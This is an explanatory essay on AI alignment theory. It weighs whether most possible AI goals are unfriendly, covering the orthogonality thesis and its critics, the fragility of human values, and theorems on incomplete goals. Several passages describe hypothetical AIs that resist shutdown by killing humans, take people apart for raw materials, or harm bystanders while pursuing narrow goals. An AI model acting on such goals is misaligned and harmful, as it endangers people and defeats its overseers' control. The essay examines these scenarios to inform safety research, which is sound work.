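# Whether most possible AI goals are unfriendly, and whether alignment research should study failures or friendliness

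## Possible minds, goals and friendliness

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose goals and conduct fit human interests. One of the field's oldest arguments is, roughly, that intelligence can serve almost any goal and few goals are compatible with human interests, so a very capable AI whose makers took no special care over its goals will probably turn out badly for people. Researchers also disagree about whether to study the particular ways AIs go wrong or to work out directly what a safe AI would be.

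A safe AI is traditionally called a *friendly AI*, meaning one whose goals and conduct remain compatible with human interests even when it is very capable. An *unfriendly AI* is a capable AI whose goals or conduct are not compatible with human interests, for whatever reason. The terms became current through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design study for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky applied "friendly" only to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, and he defined it by outward behaviour, leaving the internal design open. He answered the objection that people disagree about morality with a minimum standard. If 95% of people think it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, the builders have at least one definite target. He also described a more demanding standard, an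 AI that would do the right thing even where all of its programmers were wrong about what that was. A great many possible AIs fall between these two standards, so how rare friendliness looks depends partly on where one draws the line.

### Final goals and utility functions

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most of what agents do serves some further end. For example, a person opens a car door to get into the car, and gets into the car to drive to work. Yudkowsky called final goals supergoals and the steps toward them subgoals. In his example, an AI rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, the AI gives E a value of 12.29, which is 83% of that difference, even though it places no value on E for its own sake. If the rating of A drops to 19, the value of E falls to 8.35. A subgoal's value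 also changes with the facts, even when the final goal stays the same.

The usual mathematical form of a final goal is a *utility function*, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent with a utility function picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The formula separates the agent's beliefs (P) from its wants (U), and both affect what it does. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire, and someone who saw only the burning would guess the wrong goal.

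Yudkowsky himself thought that no single level of human psychology clearly contains a person's final goals, and no line of code in a modern AI model specifies its final goal. Describing such a system's final goal means summarising what its behaviour steers towards across many situations, and the summary may fit well or badly.

### Goal space, mind space and the meaning of "most"

*Goal space* is the set of all final goals an AI could have. It is very large even in simple cases. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, without counting differences in how strongly the AI prefers one outcome to another. *Mind space*, the set of all possible mind designs, is larger still, because two AIs can share a final goal but differ in memory, speed or style of reasoning. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treated every mind as software and argued that there are therefore infinitely many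 possible minds.

"Most" is hard to define when there are infinitely many possible programs. Adding an instruction that does nothing to a friendly program produces a different program that behaves the same way, and this step can be repeated forever. If one friendly program exists, there are therefore infinitely many, and the same is true of unfriendly programs, so simple counting gives infinity for both. Programs also cannot all have the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If each program had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero.

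Saying that most minds or most goals are unfriendly requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to parts of the space. One such rule ignores every program above a certain length and counts the rest equally. Another counts all programs but gives short ones more weight. The two rules can give different results about which minds are common. For a forecast about real AIs, the measure that matters is the probability that the methods people actually use will produce each possible mind, and those probabilities may be far from uniform.

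The main method today is *gradient descent*. A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which usually start out random. A training program runs the model on examples, scores the outputs, and calculates for each parameter whether a slight increase would improve or worsen the score. It then moves all the parameters a little in the better direction and repeats the process many times. Gradient descent is thus a search for parameters that score well in training. Nobody has to write down a final goal for the model. The score depends on the outputs, and whatever goal the model has results from the parameters that produce them.

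### Hostility, indifference and near misses

A capable AI can be unfriendly in different ways. A hostile AI, the kind familiar from films, aims to make people suffer or die. An indifferent AI has a goal that gives human welfare no weight, and it harms people as a side effect. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller that treats congestion as bad in itself, rather than because it delays people. It might run over pedestrians to keep traffic moving fast, because its goal doesn't count this as bad. He also described an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it.

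A *near miss* is an AI whose goals are almost, but not quite, friendly. The forum draft *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI) gives examples. One AI cuts a person's brain apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each hemisphere. Another stimulates everybody's pleasure centres directly because it has concluded that this is what people want. The draft suggests that such botched attempts at friendliness may deserve more fear than AIs built with no attempt at it. These thought experiments make it plausible that a near miss could be worse than an indifferent AI, but they don't show how often one would occur.

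The argument that most possible goals are unfriendly is mainly about goals that are indifferent to humans. Hostile goals, like friendly ones, are rare in goal space, because a hostile goal has to identify human beings correctly and aim to harm them. Goals that narrowly miss friendliness are presumably also rare in goal space as a whole, but they could be common among the AIs that people build, because developers who aim at friendliness are likely to land near it when they fail. The boundaries between these categories are sometimes unclear. The traffic controller, for example, is indifferent to pedestrians, but its goal is part of something its makers valued.

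### Where the argument came from

Much of *Creating Friendly AI* criticizes the habit of imagining AIs as people. A human who is punched on the nose feels the urge to punch back. Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. Retaliation is a complex product of evolution, and he saw no reason for it to appear in source code unless someone put it there. By the same reasoning, kindness would not appear on its own either, since it is also a complex product of evolution.

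The book is in some respects more hopeful than the argument that grew out of it. Yudkowsky called the fear of minds in general unfounded, meaning that humans inherited a tendency to abuse power that other minds need not share. He expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. This estimate assumed that engineers would understand how their AI worked. Friendliness would become harder to secure, he wrote, if computing power became so plentiful that developers could evolve an AI by trial and selection without understanding it. Gradient descent is a different procedure from evolution, but it also lets developers obtain a capable system without designing the mechanism inside.

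On 25 June 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post called "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", which contains the picture that most readers remember. It shows mind space as a sphere. All humans occupy one tiny dot, since members of a single species share a brain architecture. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people, and around that is a larger volume of everything such people might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds minds in general. On this picture, AIs do not form a natural class, because "artificial intelligence" covers nearly everything outside the dot, so asking what AIs will do is a trick question.

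Yudkowsky used the sphere to warn against generalising about minds. Among the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, a claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. He told readers to resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do. The warning applies to both "all AIs will be benevolent" and "all AIs will be hostile".

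That is much weaker than the claim that most minds are unfriendly, and the size of the space does not establish the stronger claim. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement on a website of explanatory articles, gives an example in which a designer faces a billion yes-or-no choices, which allow at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct minds. Suppose, for illustration, that friendliness required 20 of those choices to go one particular way and left the others free. Friendly minds would then make up 1 in 2^20 of the total, or about one in a million, and the share would be the same with a trillion choices. If friendliness depended on a single choice, half of all minds would be friendly. The share depends on how tightly friendliness constrains a design, which a picture of a small dot in a vast sphere does not show. The dot does not represent the friendly minds either, since it marks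 minds built like human ones and a friendly mind need not be built that way.

The same Arbital page allows for claims about what most minds are like. It also gives some reason for hope, because even if most minds have some unwelcome property, a space this wide may well contain a special design that lacks it. Friendly minds could make up only one in a million possible minds and still be astronomically numerous.

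### The argument in four premises

By 2016 Yudkowsky was presenting his case as a numbered list. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom he had challenged to say which items he denied, replied point by point on his blog. The list opens with the claim that intelligence can be directed toward "any compact goal" and that AIs are not automatically nice. Next comes the claim that an AI does not need to hate people to hurt them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a use for the atoms in human bodies. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest of the opening item too full of jargon to be sure of. A sceptic can grant that much at little cost, because the conclusion about goal space needs several further steps:

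1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A highly capable AI could have almost any final goal.
2. Friendly goals are a small part of goal space.
3. Most other goals are dangerous in a capable agent.
4. The way people make AIs does not favour the friendly part of goal space enough to offset its smallness.

If all four premises hold, a capable AI will probably be unfriendly and dangerous. Premise 1 is the *orthogonality thesis*, which implies that high intelligence does not rule out any goals. If high intelligence made an AI benevolent, it would not matter that friendly goals are rare. Premise 2 usually rests on the idea that human values have many parts and that losing one can ruin the result. Premise 3 is needed because an odd goal might be harmless.

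Premise 4 moves from the share of possible goals that are friendly to the probability that an AI will be friendly. Let f be the friendly share of goal space under some measure, and suppose AI development is r times as likely to produce any given friendly goal as any given unfriendly one. The probability of a friendly result is then fr / (fr + 1 − f). If f is one in a million, that probability is one in a million when r is 1, about 0.1% when r is a thousand, and roughly one half when r is a million. A simple *counting argument* goes straight from the small share to a small probability, which assumes that r is close to 1. The careful form of premise 4 requires only that r is not large enough to offset the small share.

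Two ambiguities in the list can make the argument look stronger than it is. The first is the meaning of "friendly". If it means close to ideal, premise 2 is easy to believe, but premise 3 is weaker because many of the goals that don't count as friendly are mediocre but safe. If it means only that people survive and keep control of their lives, premise 3 is stronger, but premise 2 is harder to establish. The argument has to use one meaning throughout. The second ambiguity is in the phrase "without special care". AI companies now routinely train their chatbots to behave acceptably, so premise 4 applies to current systems only if it means that this training, too, is not enough.

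### The question of method

Researchers who want a friendly AI can collect imagined, observed or deliberately produced failures and learn from each what to prevent. They can also try to define friendliness and derive a design or training method from the definition. The second approach seems better if the ways to fail vastly outnumber the ways to succeed, because ruling out a thousand failures would leave nearly all of them and might not bring researchers closer to knowing what friendliness is. Yudkowsky reasoned somewhat like this in a 2001 book, where he wrote that the field was not about "drawing up endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow". But he also used a series of imagined "failures of Friendliness" in the book, such as a subgoal that overrides the goal it was meant to serve, to work out what the design had to withstand. The argument for starting with a definition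 is also weaker than it looks. Many failures may share a few causes, so understanding one well can help explain countless others. And friendly goals that are unlikely to arise by accident may be just as hard to describe correctly, so that an error in the description produces goals that are close to friendly but still wrong.

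## Whether intelligence limits what an AI can want

If premise 1 is true, it is unsafe to infer from an AI's intelligence that it will be good, or at least sensible. Many people make this inference, assuming that a mind much smarter than a human one would see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), a psychology paper, describes a consistent tendency to infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence.

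### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named premise 1 the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. A superintelligent AI could therefore, in principle, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

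Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Many philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. Bostrom took an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his own future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

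Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent also has a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he added that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal could be hard in practice even for people who knew how to build one.

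His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defended a narrower version and conceded that the original, "taken literally, is false". An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the smarter agent it could become (roughly, a true sentence that the smarter agent could not itself prove). Armstrong excluded all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. For AIs that people could actually build, he argued for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

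### Three claims that share a name

"Can exist" is a low bar. As *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out, an agent could exist for every pairing of intelligence and goal even if some pairings were far more natural and likely than others. A seven-foot jockey breaks no law of nature, but height and riding racehorses for a living are hardly unrelated. People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

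- **Possibility:** for almost any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it.
- **No extra difficulty:** such an agent is no harder to build, and works no worse, than an equally intelligent agent with a different goal, apart from whatever makes the goal itself hard to achieve.
- **Independence:** among the AIs that people will in fact build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. In symbols, P(g | i) = P(g) for every goal g and every level of intelligence i.

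*A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal to the claim that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence. Premise 1 needs only the first claim, but that claim isn't enough to support a forecast about real AIs.

The no-extra-difficulty claim comes from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, where it is the strong form of the thesis. In the page's example, aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, so it should be able to answer them equally well. People would fail at some goals however much the aliens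 paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but the difficulty would then lie in the goal rather than in the mind that has it.

This example gives good support to the idea that a paperclip-loving mind would work as well as any other, but less to the idea that such a mind would be as easy to build. The aliens are paying people who already have goals, whereas an engineer has to produce a new mind that wants paperclips.

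### Why better beliefs need not change a goal

One argument for the thesis draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Knowing that rain is coming makes a person take an umbrella only if the person wants to stay dry. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent acts only if it has a desire as well as beliefs.
2. Greater intelligence gives the agent more accurate beliefs and better reasoning about them.
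3. More accurate beliefs and better reasoning do not add up to a new final desire.
4. An agent can therefore become much more intelligent and keep the final goal it had before.

Arbital gives a version that doesn't depend on Hume's theory of the mind. A paperclip maximiser needs to answer only questions of fact, above all how many paperclips each possible plan would produce. The value of human life plays no part in its calculation, so it can take a person apart for raw materials without disagreeing with anyone about that value. On this account, the thesis is compatible with some moral claims being objectively true, and the maximiser's behaviour would be no evidence against them.

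Philosophers dispute Hume's view, but Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold without it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, yet it still searches effectively for ways to reach some result.

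The Humean argument removes an obstacle to the possibility claim, but it doesn't show how to make an agent with a given goal. It also has little bearing on whether intelligence and goals are independent, because even if beliefs never produce desires, a single training process could produce both.

### Swapping the goal in a planner

The constructive argument describes an agent and then changes its goal. It relies on the way the expected-utility formula keeps beliefs and goals apart:

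1. Take a planner that can generate possible actions and predict the outcomes of each one.
2. Let it score those outcomes with a utility function U and choose the action with the highest expected score.
3. Replace U with a different function, U′, and leave the rest of the planner alone.
4. The new planner predicts and searches as well as the old one, but it steers towards different outcomes.

A navigation app is loosely similar, since it can use the same map and search to find the fastest route, the cheapest route or the route with the most left turns.

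The most general example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that learns to earn as much as possible of whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI is incomputable, so it could never be run. Armstrong tried to extend the argument to real machines with a thought experiment. Suppose an AIXI-like agent with some goal G had to design the best AI for achieving G that could exist in our universe. If it succeeded, an intelligent AI with goal G could exist, even though its designer could not. Someone who thinks that no intelligent AI could have certain goals must think that the designer would fail for those goals. They must also think that a human society would fail to build such an AI, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive. Few societies would have a strong motive to build an AI that pursues a goal like making paperclips, so Armstrong imagined a powerful being that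 threatens the society unless it builds the AI, but promises never to run it.

This moves the burden of proof to the critic, who has to say what would go wrong. The critic can still answer that for some goals every designer would fail, so this isn't a proof. Armstrong wrote that his arguments make the thesis more likely for buildable AIs without proving it.

He also described a way to build a superintelligent agent with a chosen goal, G. It combines an AI of roughly human ability that has this goal with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The weaker AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the one that best serves G. If superintelligence could exist only alongside certain goals, such an Oracle would have to be impossible. However, the pair can choose only among actions that one of them has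 thought of. If the weaker AI has to come up with all of them, the combined system may fall well short of superintelligence.

For planners whose goal can be replaced, the constructive argument supports the claims that they could be built with other goals and that doing so would add no extra difficulty. The argument doesn't show that every design allows such a replacement. Arbital concedes that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that redesigning it to have the goal of making diamonds would not be easy. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no obvious separate part that holds its goal, so the argument applies less directly to current AI models.

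Reinforcement learning offers some evidence of a different kind. This training method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a score called reward. Dung observed in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that developers can train very capable systems on almost any reward, including trivial ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because this earned points. Dung's view that the reward determines a system's final goal, in a loose, behavioural sense, is open to question. He left open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could come from as wide a range of rewards as skill at a video game can.

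There is less direct evidence that intelligence and goals are independent. Armstrong pointed out that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. A few chosen examples aren't enough to measure a correlation, and all of these are human.

### Whether the AI would think better of it

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the usual case for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Its premise that superintelligent AI would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, including reflecting on their goals. Its other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accepted each premise in its own sense but denied that the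 two together yield the conclusion, because they concern different kinds of intelligence.

Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that such a system could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't suppose it could realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon found this distinction arbitrary. They compared a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. A Go program that starts thinking about its electricity supply has already widened its view as a general does, so they asked why it would stop before questioning its own final goal.

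Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the AI could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard to judge whether another goal was better, and the only one it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has. Müller and Cannon's general fits this reply quite well, since she gives up a battle to help win the war without questioning whether to win it.

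An AI can change its goal when the change serves its current goal. Häggström imagined a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will leave more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

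Humans seem to revise their final goals for less calculating reasons. Dung suggested that the closest human equivalent of an AI's final goal might be a basic drive, such as the drive to breathe, which people don't reason themselves out of. He also suggested that humans and AIs may differ in this respect. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its real final goal. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that such fixed final goals are possible.

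The assumption is reasonable for a planner with an explicit utility function, but less so for an AI whose goals are loosely connected and partly conflict, as human goals do. Reflection could change such an AI's goals considerably, so Müller and Cannon's doubt applies more strongly to it. But the change would depend on the goals the AI already had, and it might not bring them closer to human interests.

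### Moral truths that motivate

An objective morality could give the AI a standard other than its present goal. According to Häggström, this requires that an objectively true morality exists (moral realism), that every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that every such agent that learns it acts on it. The last condition is a strong kind of *moral internalism*, the view that making a moral judgement involves being motivated to act on it. If all three conditions hold, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would give up its goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be false. Häggström called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and was sceptical of it, but gave it a probability above zero.

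Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them, and 45% rejected it or leaned that way. Assuming that the same people answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% favoured both views. Many internalists hold a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

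Dung's main reply is that internalism doesn't predict what a machine will do. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no pull to act on it. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but would deny that the professor makes genuine moral judgements. Dung remarks that this is not comforting, because if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude only that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement.

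A critic could make the stronger claim that truly understanding morality changes what any mind wants. That claim contradicts the thesis, but the critic then has to explain what the paperclip maximiser can't do. If it perfectly predicts what people will call right and wrong, and has no trouble with physics or engineering, then lacking "true understanding" makes it no less powerful. Bostrom made a related point when he allowed that an agent might be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

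The Tall Order would not guarantee human survival either. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. An AI that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure.

Dung discusses a more modest objection about learning. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that sensitivity to moral features and to other features of the world may develop together, and he cited cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. Dung answered that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This defends the possibility claim, but independence is more open to the objection. If learning to understand people tended to bring some concern for them, more intelligent AIs would more often have that concern, even though exceptions remained possible.

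### Goals that do not fit or do not last

Some goals are too complex for a weak mind, because its model of the world is too simple to express them. This refutes the claim that every level of intelligence can go with every goal, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thought the argument killed the thesis "stone-dead". But Bostrom and Armstrong had already excluded these cases, and such cases don't affect premise 1, which concerns highly capable AIs. If anything, greater intelligence makes more goals available, including complicated ones such as looking after people.

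Other goals stop making sense as an agent learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, a problem de Blanc called an ontological crisis. An AI told to maximise phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, would face this problem when it learned modern chemistry. De Blanc argued that agents need a well-defined procedure for translating old goals into new terms.

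William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, turned this into an objection. He thought humans survive changes of worldview because their values are fluid and many perspectives compete inside one brain. If only minds of this kind can do pioneering science, then an AI clever enough to be dangerous must also have values that can drift, so it won't stay devoted to paperclips. Gillis took little comfort from this, since the AI might drift to an equally alien goal before doing its damage.

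The objection works only if there is no other way through an ontological crisis, which Gillis suggests but doesn't show. Many goals also refer to things that survive a change of theory. People went on wanting chairs after physicists discovered that chairs are mostly empty space, and a paperclip is no harder to recognise than a chair. Still, if only certain goals could survive a mind's growth, this would count against the no-extra-difficulty claim. Arbital accepts this, because the strong form is false if every goal except kindness is especially hard to keep.

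Recent critics focus on how minds arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a forum essay, grants that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal is logically possible. But it argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence, keeping options open and better models of the world for their own sake will have an advantage. Goals would therefore tend to converge on increasing intelligence, which might not suit humans. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a paperclip maximiser also has good reason to seek intelligence and keep its options open, as a means to making paperclips.

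*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls scenarios that separate intelligence from values highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in living things to aid survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to share some values. Bostrom had similarly expected aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, but he thought an artificial mind need not care about any of them. The way organisms became intelligent doesn't rule out other routes to intelligence.

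Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictured these disputes in terms of a space of possible goals, through which an AI's final goal may move as the AI learns and reflects. On the orthogonality thesis, most points are places where the goal could settle, while on the Moral Realism Tall Order there is only one. Gillis and the selection argument suggest that there could be a limited number, in which case designers would need to start the AI at a point from which its goal will drift to a good one.

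### From possible goals to likely ones

The possibility claim holds up well against these objections if it excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too unwieldy to use. The Tall Order remains the main way it could fail. The no-extra-difficulty claim is plausible for planners with a replaceable goal but uncertain for other designs. The independence claim has the least support, and there are decent reasons to doubt it.

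Even if all three claims were true, they would not show that most goals are unfriendly. The possibility claim implies that highly intelligent AIs can be friendly or unfriendly, but it doesn't imply anything about the proportions. Similarly, a bag with at least one marble of every colour might be almost entirely red or contain a single red marble. The no-extra-difficulty claim compares minds with different goals, so it doesn't imply how many goals are unfriendly. The independence claim could be true even if every AI were friendly. If developers always gave their AIs friendly goals, at every level of intelligence, then intelligence and goals would be uncorrelated.

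The thesis also doesn't identify the goals that training will produce. Armstrong expected the first human-level AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, probably aimed at a narrow range of possible goals. He thought the thesis was mainly a warning to designers that intelligence alone won't secure good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise uses it only to argue that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power, so its makers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that it will be safe.

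## How small the friendly part of goal space is

Premise 2 is that friendly goals are a small part of goal space. If most goals suited people, they would have little to fear even if a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal. The best-known case for the premise is Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

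He accepted that the future didn't have to look human, and was happy to imagine a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures no human could understand. But he thought such a future would come about only if something valued it, and the wish for a rich and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. An AI with every human value except this one might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He also imagined an AI that values the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Another AI might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so nobody would enjoy them. He said he didn't know whether this last case was possible.

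One objection is that any capable agent needs something like boredom, because an agent that only repeats itself never finds better options. Yudkowsky answered that finding better options requires only limited exploration. A diner who wants nothing but good food will try some restaurants, pick the best, and eat there every night. People want novelty even after they have found the best restaurant, and he thought most possible goal-directed agents would not.

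### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky wrote that value "isn't just complicated, it's fragile", which are separate claims. A goal is complex if it takes a long description to state, and fragile if a small error in that description ruins the result. A four-digit PIN is simple but fragile, since one wrong digit makes it useless. A novel is complex but robust, since readers can follow it despite hundreds of misprints.

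Complexity alone doesn't determine how rare friendly goals are. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's example of a 1,000-byte exact definition of worthwhile happiness. Yudkowsky thought that mutating the definition would rapidly reduce the value an AI created by following it. A thousand bytes is 8,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices. As with the designer who faced a billion such choices, the share of possible definitions that are acceptable depends on how many choices have to be right. That share is one in 2^8,000 if all of them have to be right, and one in 2^1,000 if 7,000 could change without much harm.

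Yudkowsky claimed that more than one possible error is fatal, not that every error is. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and thought that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he added that if an alien species had evolved just these three, humans might want to be friends with it. That makes the set of friendly goals a good deal larger than exact human morality, although sympathy and boredom may themselves take a long time to describe.

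### Three goods and twelve units

Whether leaving out one value ruins the whole outcome depends on how the values combine. Suppose people care about three goods, but an AI's goal includes only the first two. If the AI has twelve units of resources to divide, it will give six to each of the first two goods and none to the third.

If the true value is the product of the three amounts, the best division gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the AI's gives 6 × 6 × 0 = 0, so the omission loses all the value. If the true value is instead the sum of their square roots, the best division gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the AI's gives about 2.45 + 2.45 + 0 = 4.9, so the omission loses less than a fifth of the value.

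The damage also depends on the kind of error. When value is a product, leaving out one good reduces it to zero, but giving a good the wrong weight may not do much damage. In the earlier example, if the AI's goal undercounts the third good by taking its square root before multiplying, the AI divides the units into 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4. The true value is then about 55, or 86% of the best possible.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the value of humanity's long-run future may well be many factors multiplied together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In its toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034. The model also implies that only about 1.5% of futures score at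 least half as high as the 99.9th-percentile one.

However, their standard is very demanding. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like and at peace, with little animal suffering. They think even this might fall far short of the best humanity could achieve, for example because it is too small. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could achieve across all reachable galaxies. They found that most plausible moral views are "fussy" in this way. The main exception, which they consider rather implausible, is a view that puts a low ceiling on the value humanity can add and lets good things offset bad ones before applying the ceiling.

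Most people would call an AI that brought about the common-sense utopia friendly. So this argument supports premise 2 if "friendly" means close to the best possible, but it does little to show that goals compatible with human survival and freedom are rare. A narrow target can also be easy to hit when people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common.

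### Theorems about incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about goals that omit some of what people want. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a goal that mentions only J of these attributes (J < L) and keeps changing the world to better satisfy that goal.

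If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, as the square-root example shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell went on to identify when it is. Pick any level of human utility, however low. The robot is certain to push the world below that level, whichever attributes its goal mentions, if two conditions hold:

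- **Extremes are bad or impossible.** A large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- **Something omitted can get very bad.** At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for instance, if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, increasing any attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases. Many things that people value fit this description. The second condition is harder to meet. In the square-root example, the third good can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. The harm from an AI ignoring jazz would be limited in the same way, but an AI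 that ignored the oxygen content of the air could kill everyone. The theorem therefore supports fragility for goals that omit something people can't do without.

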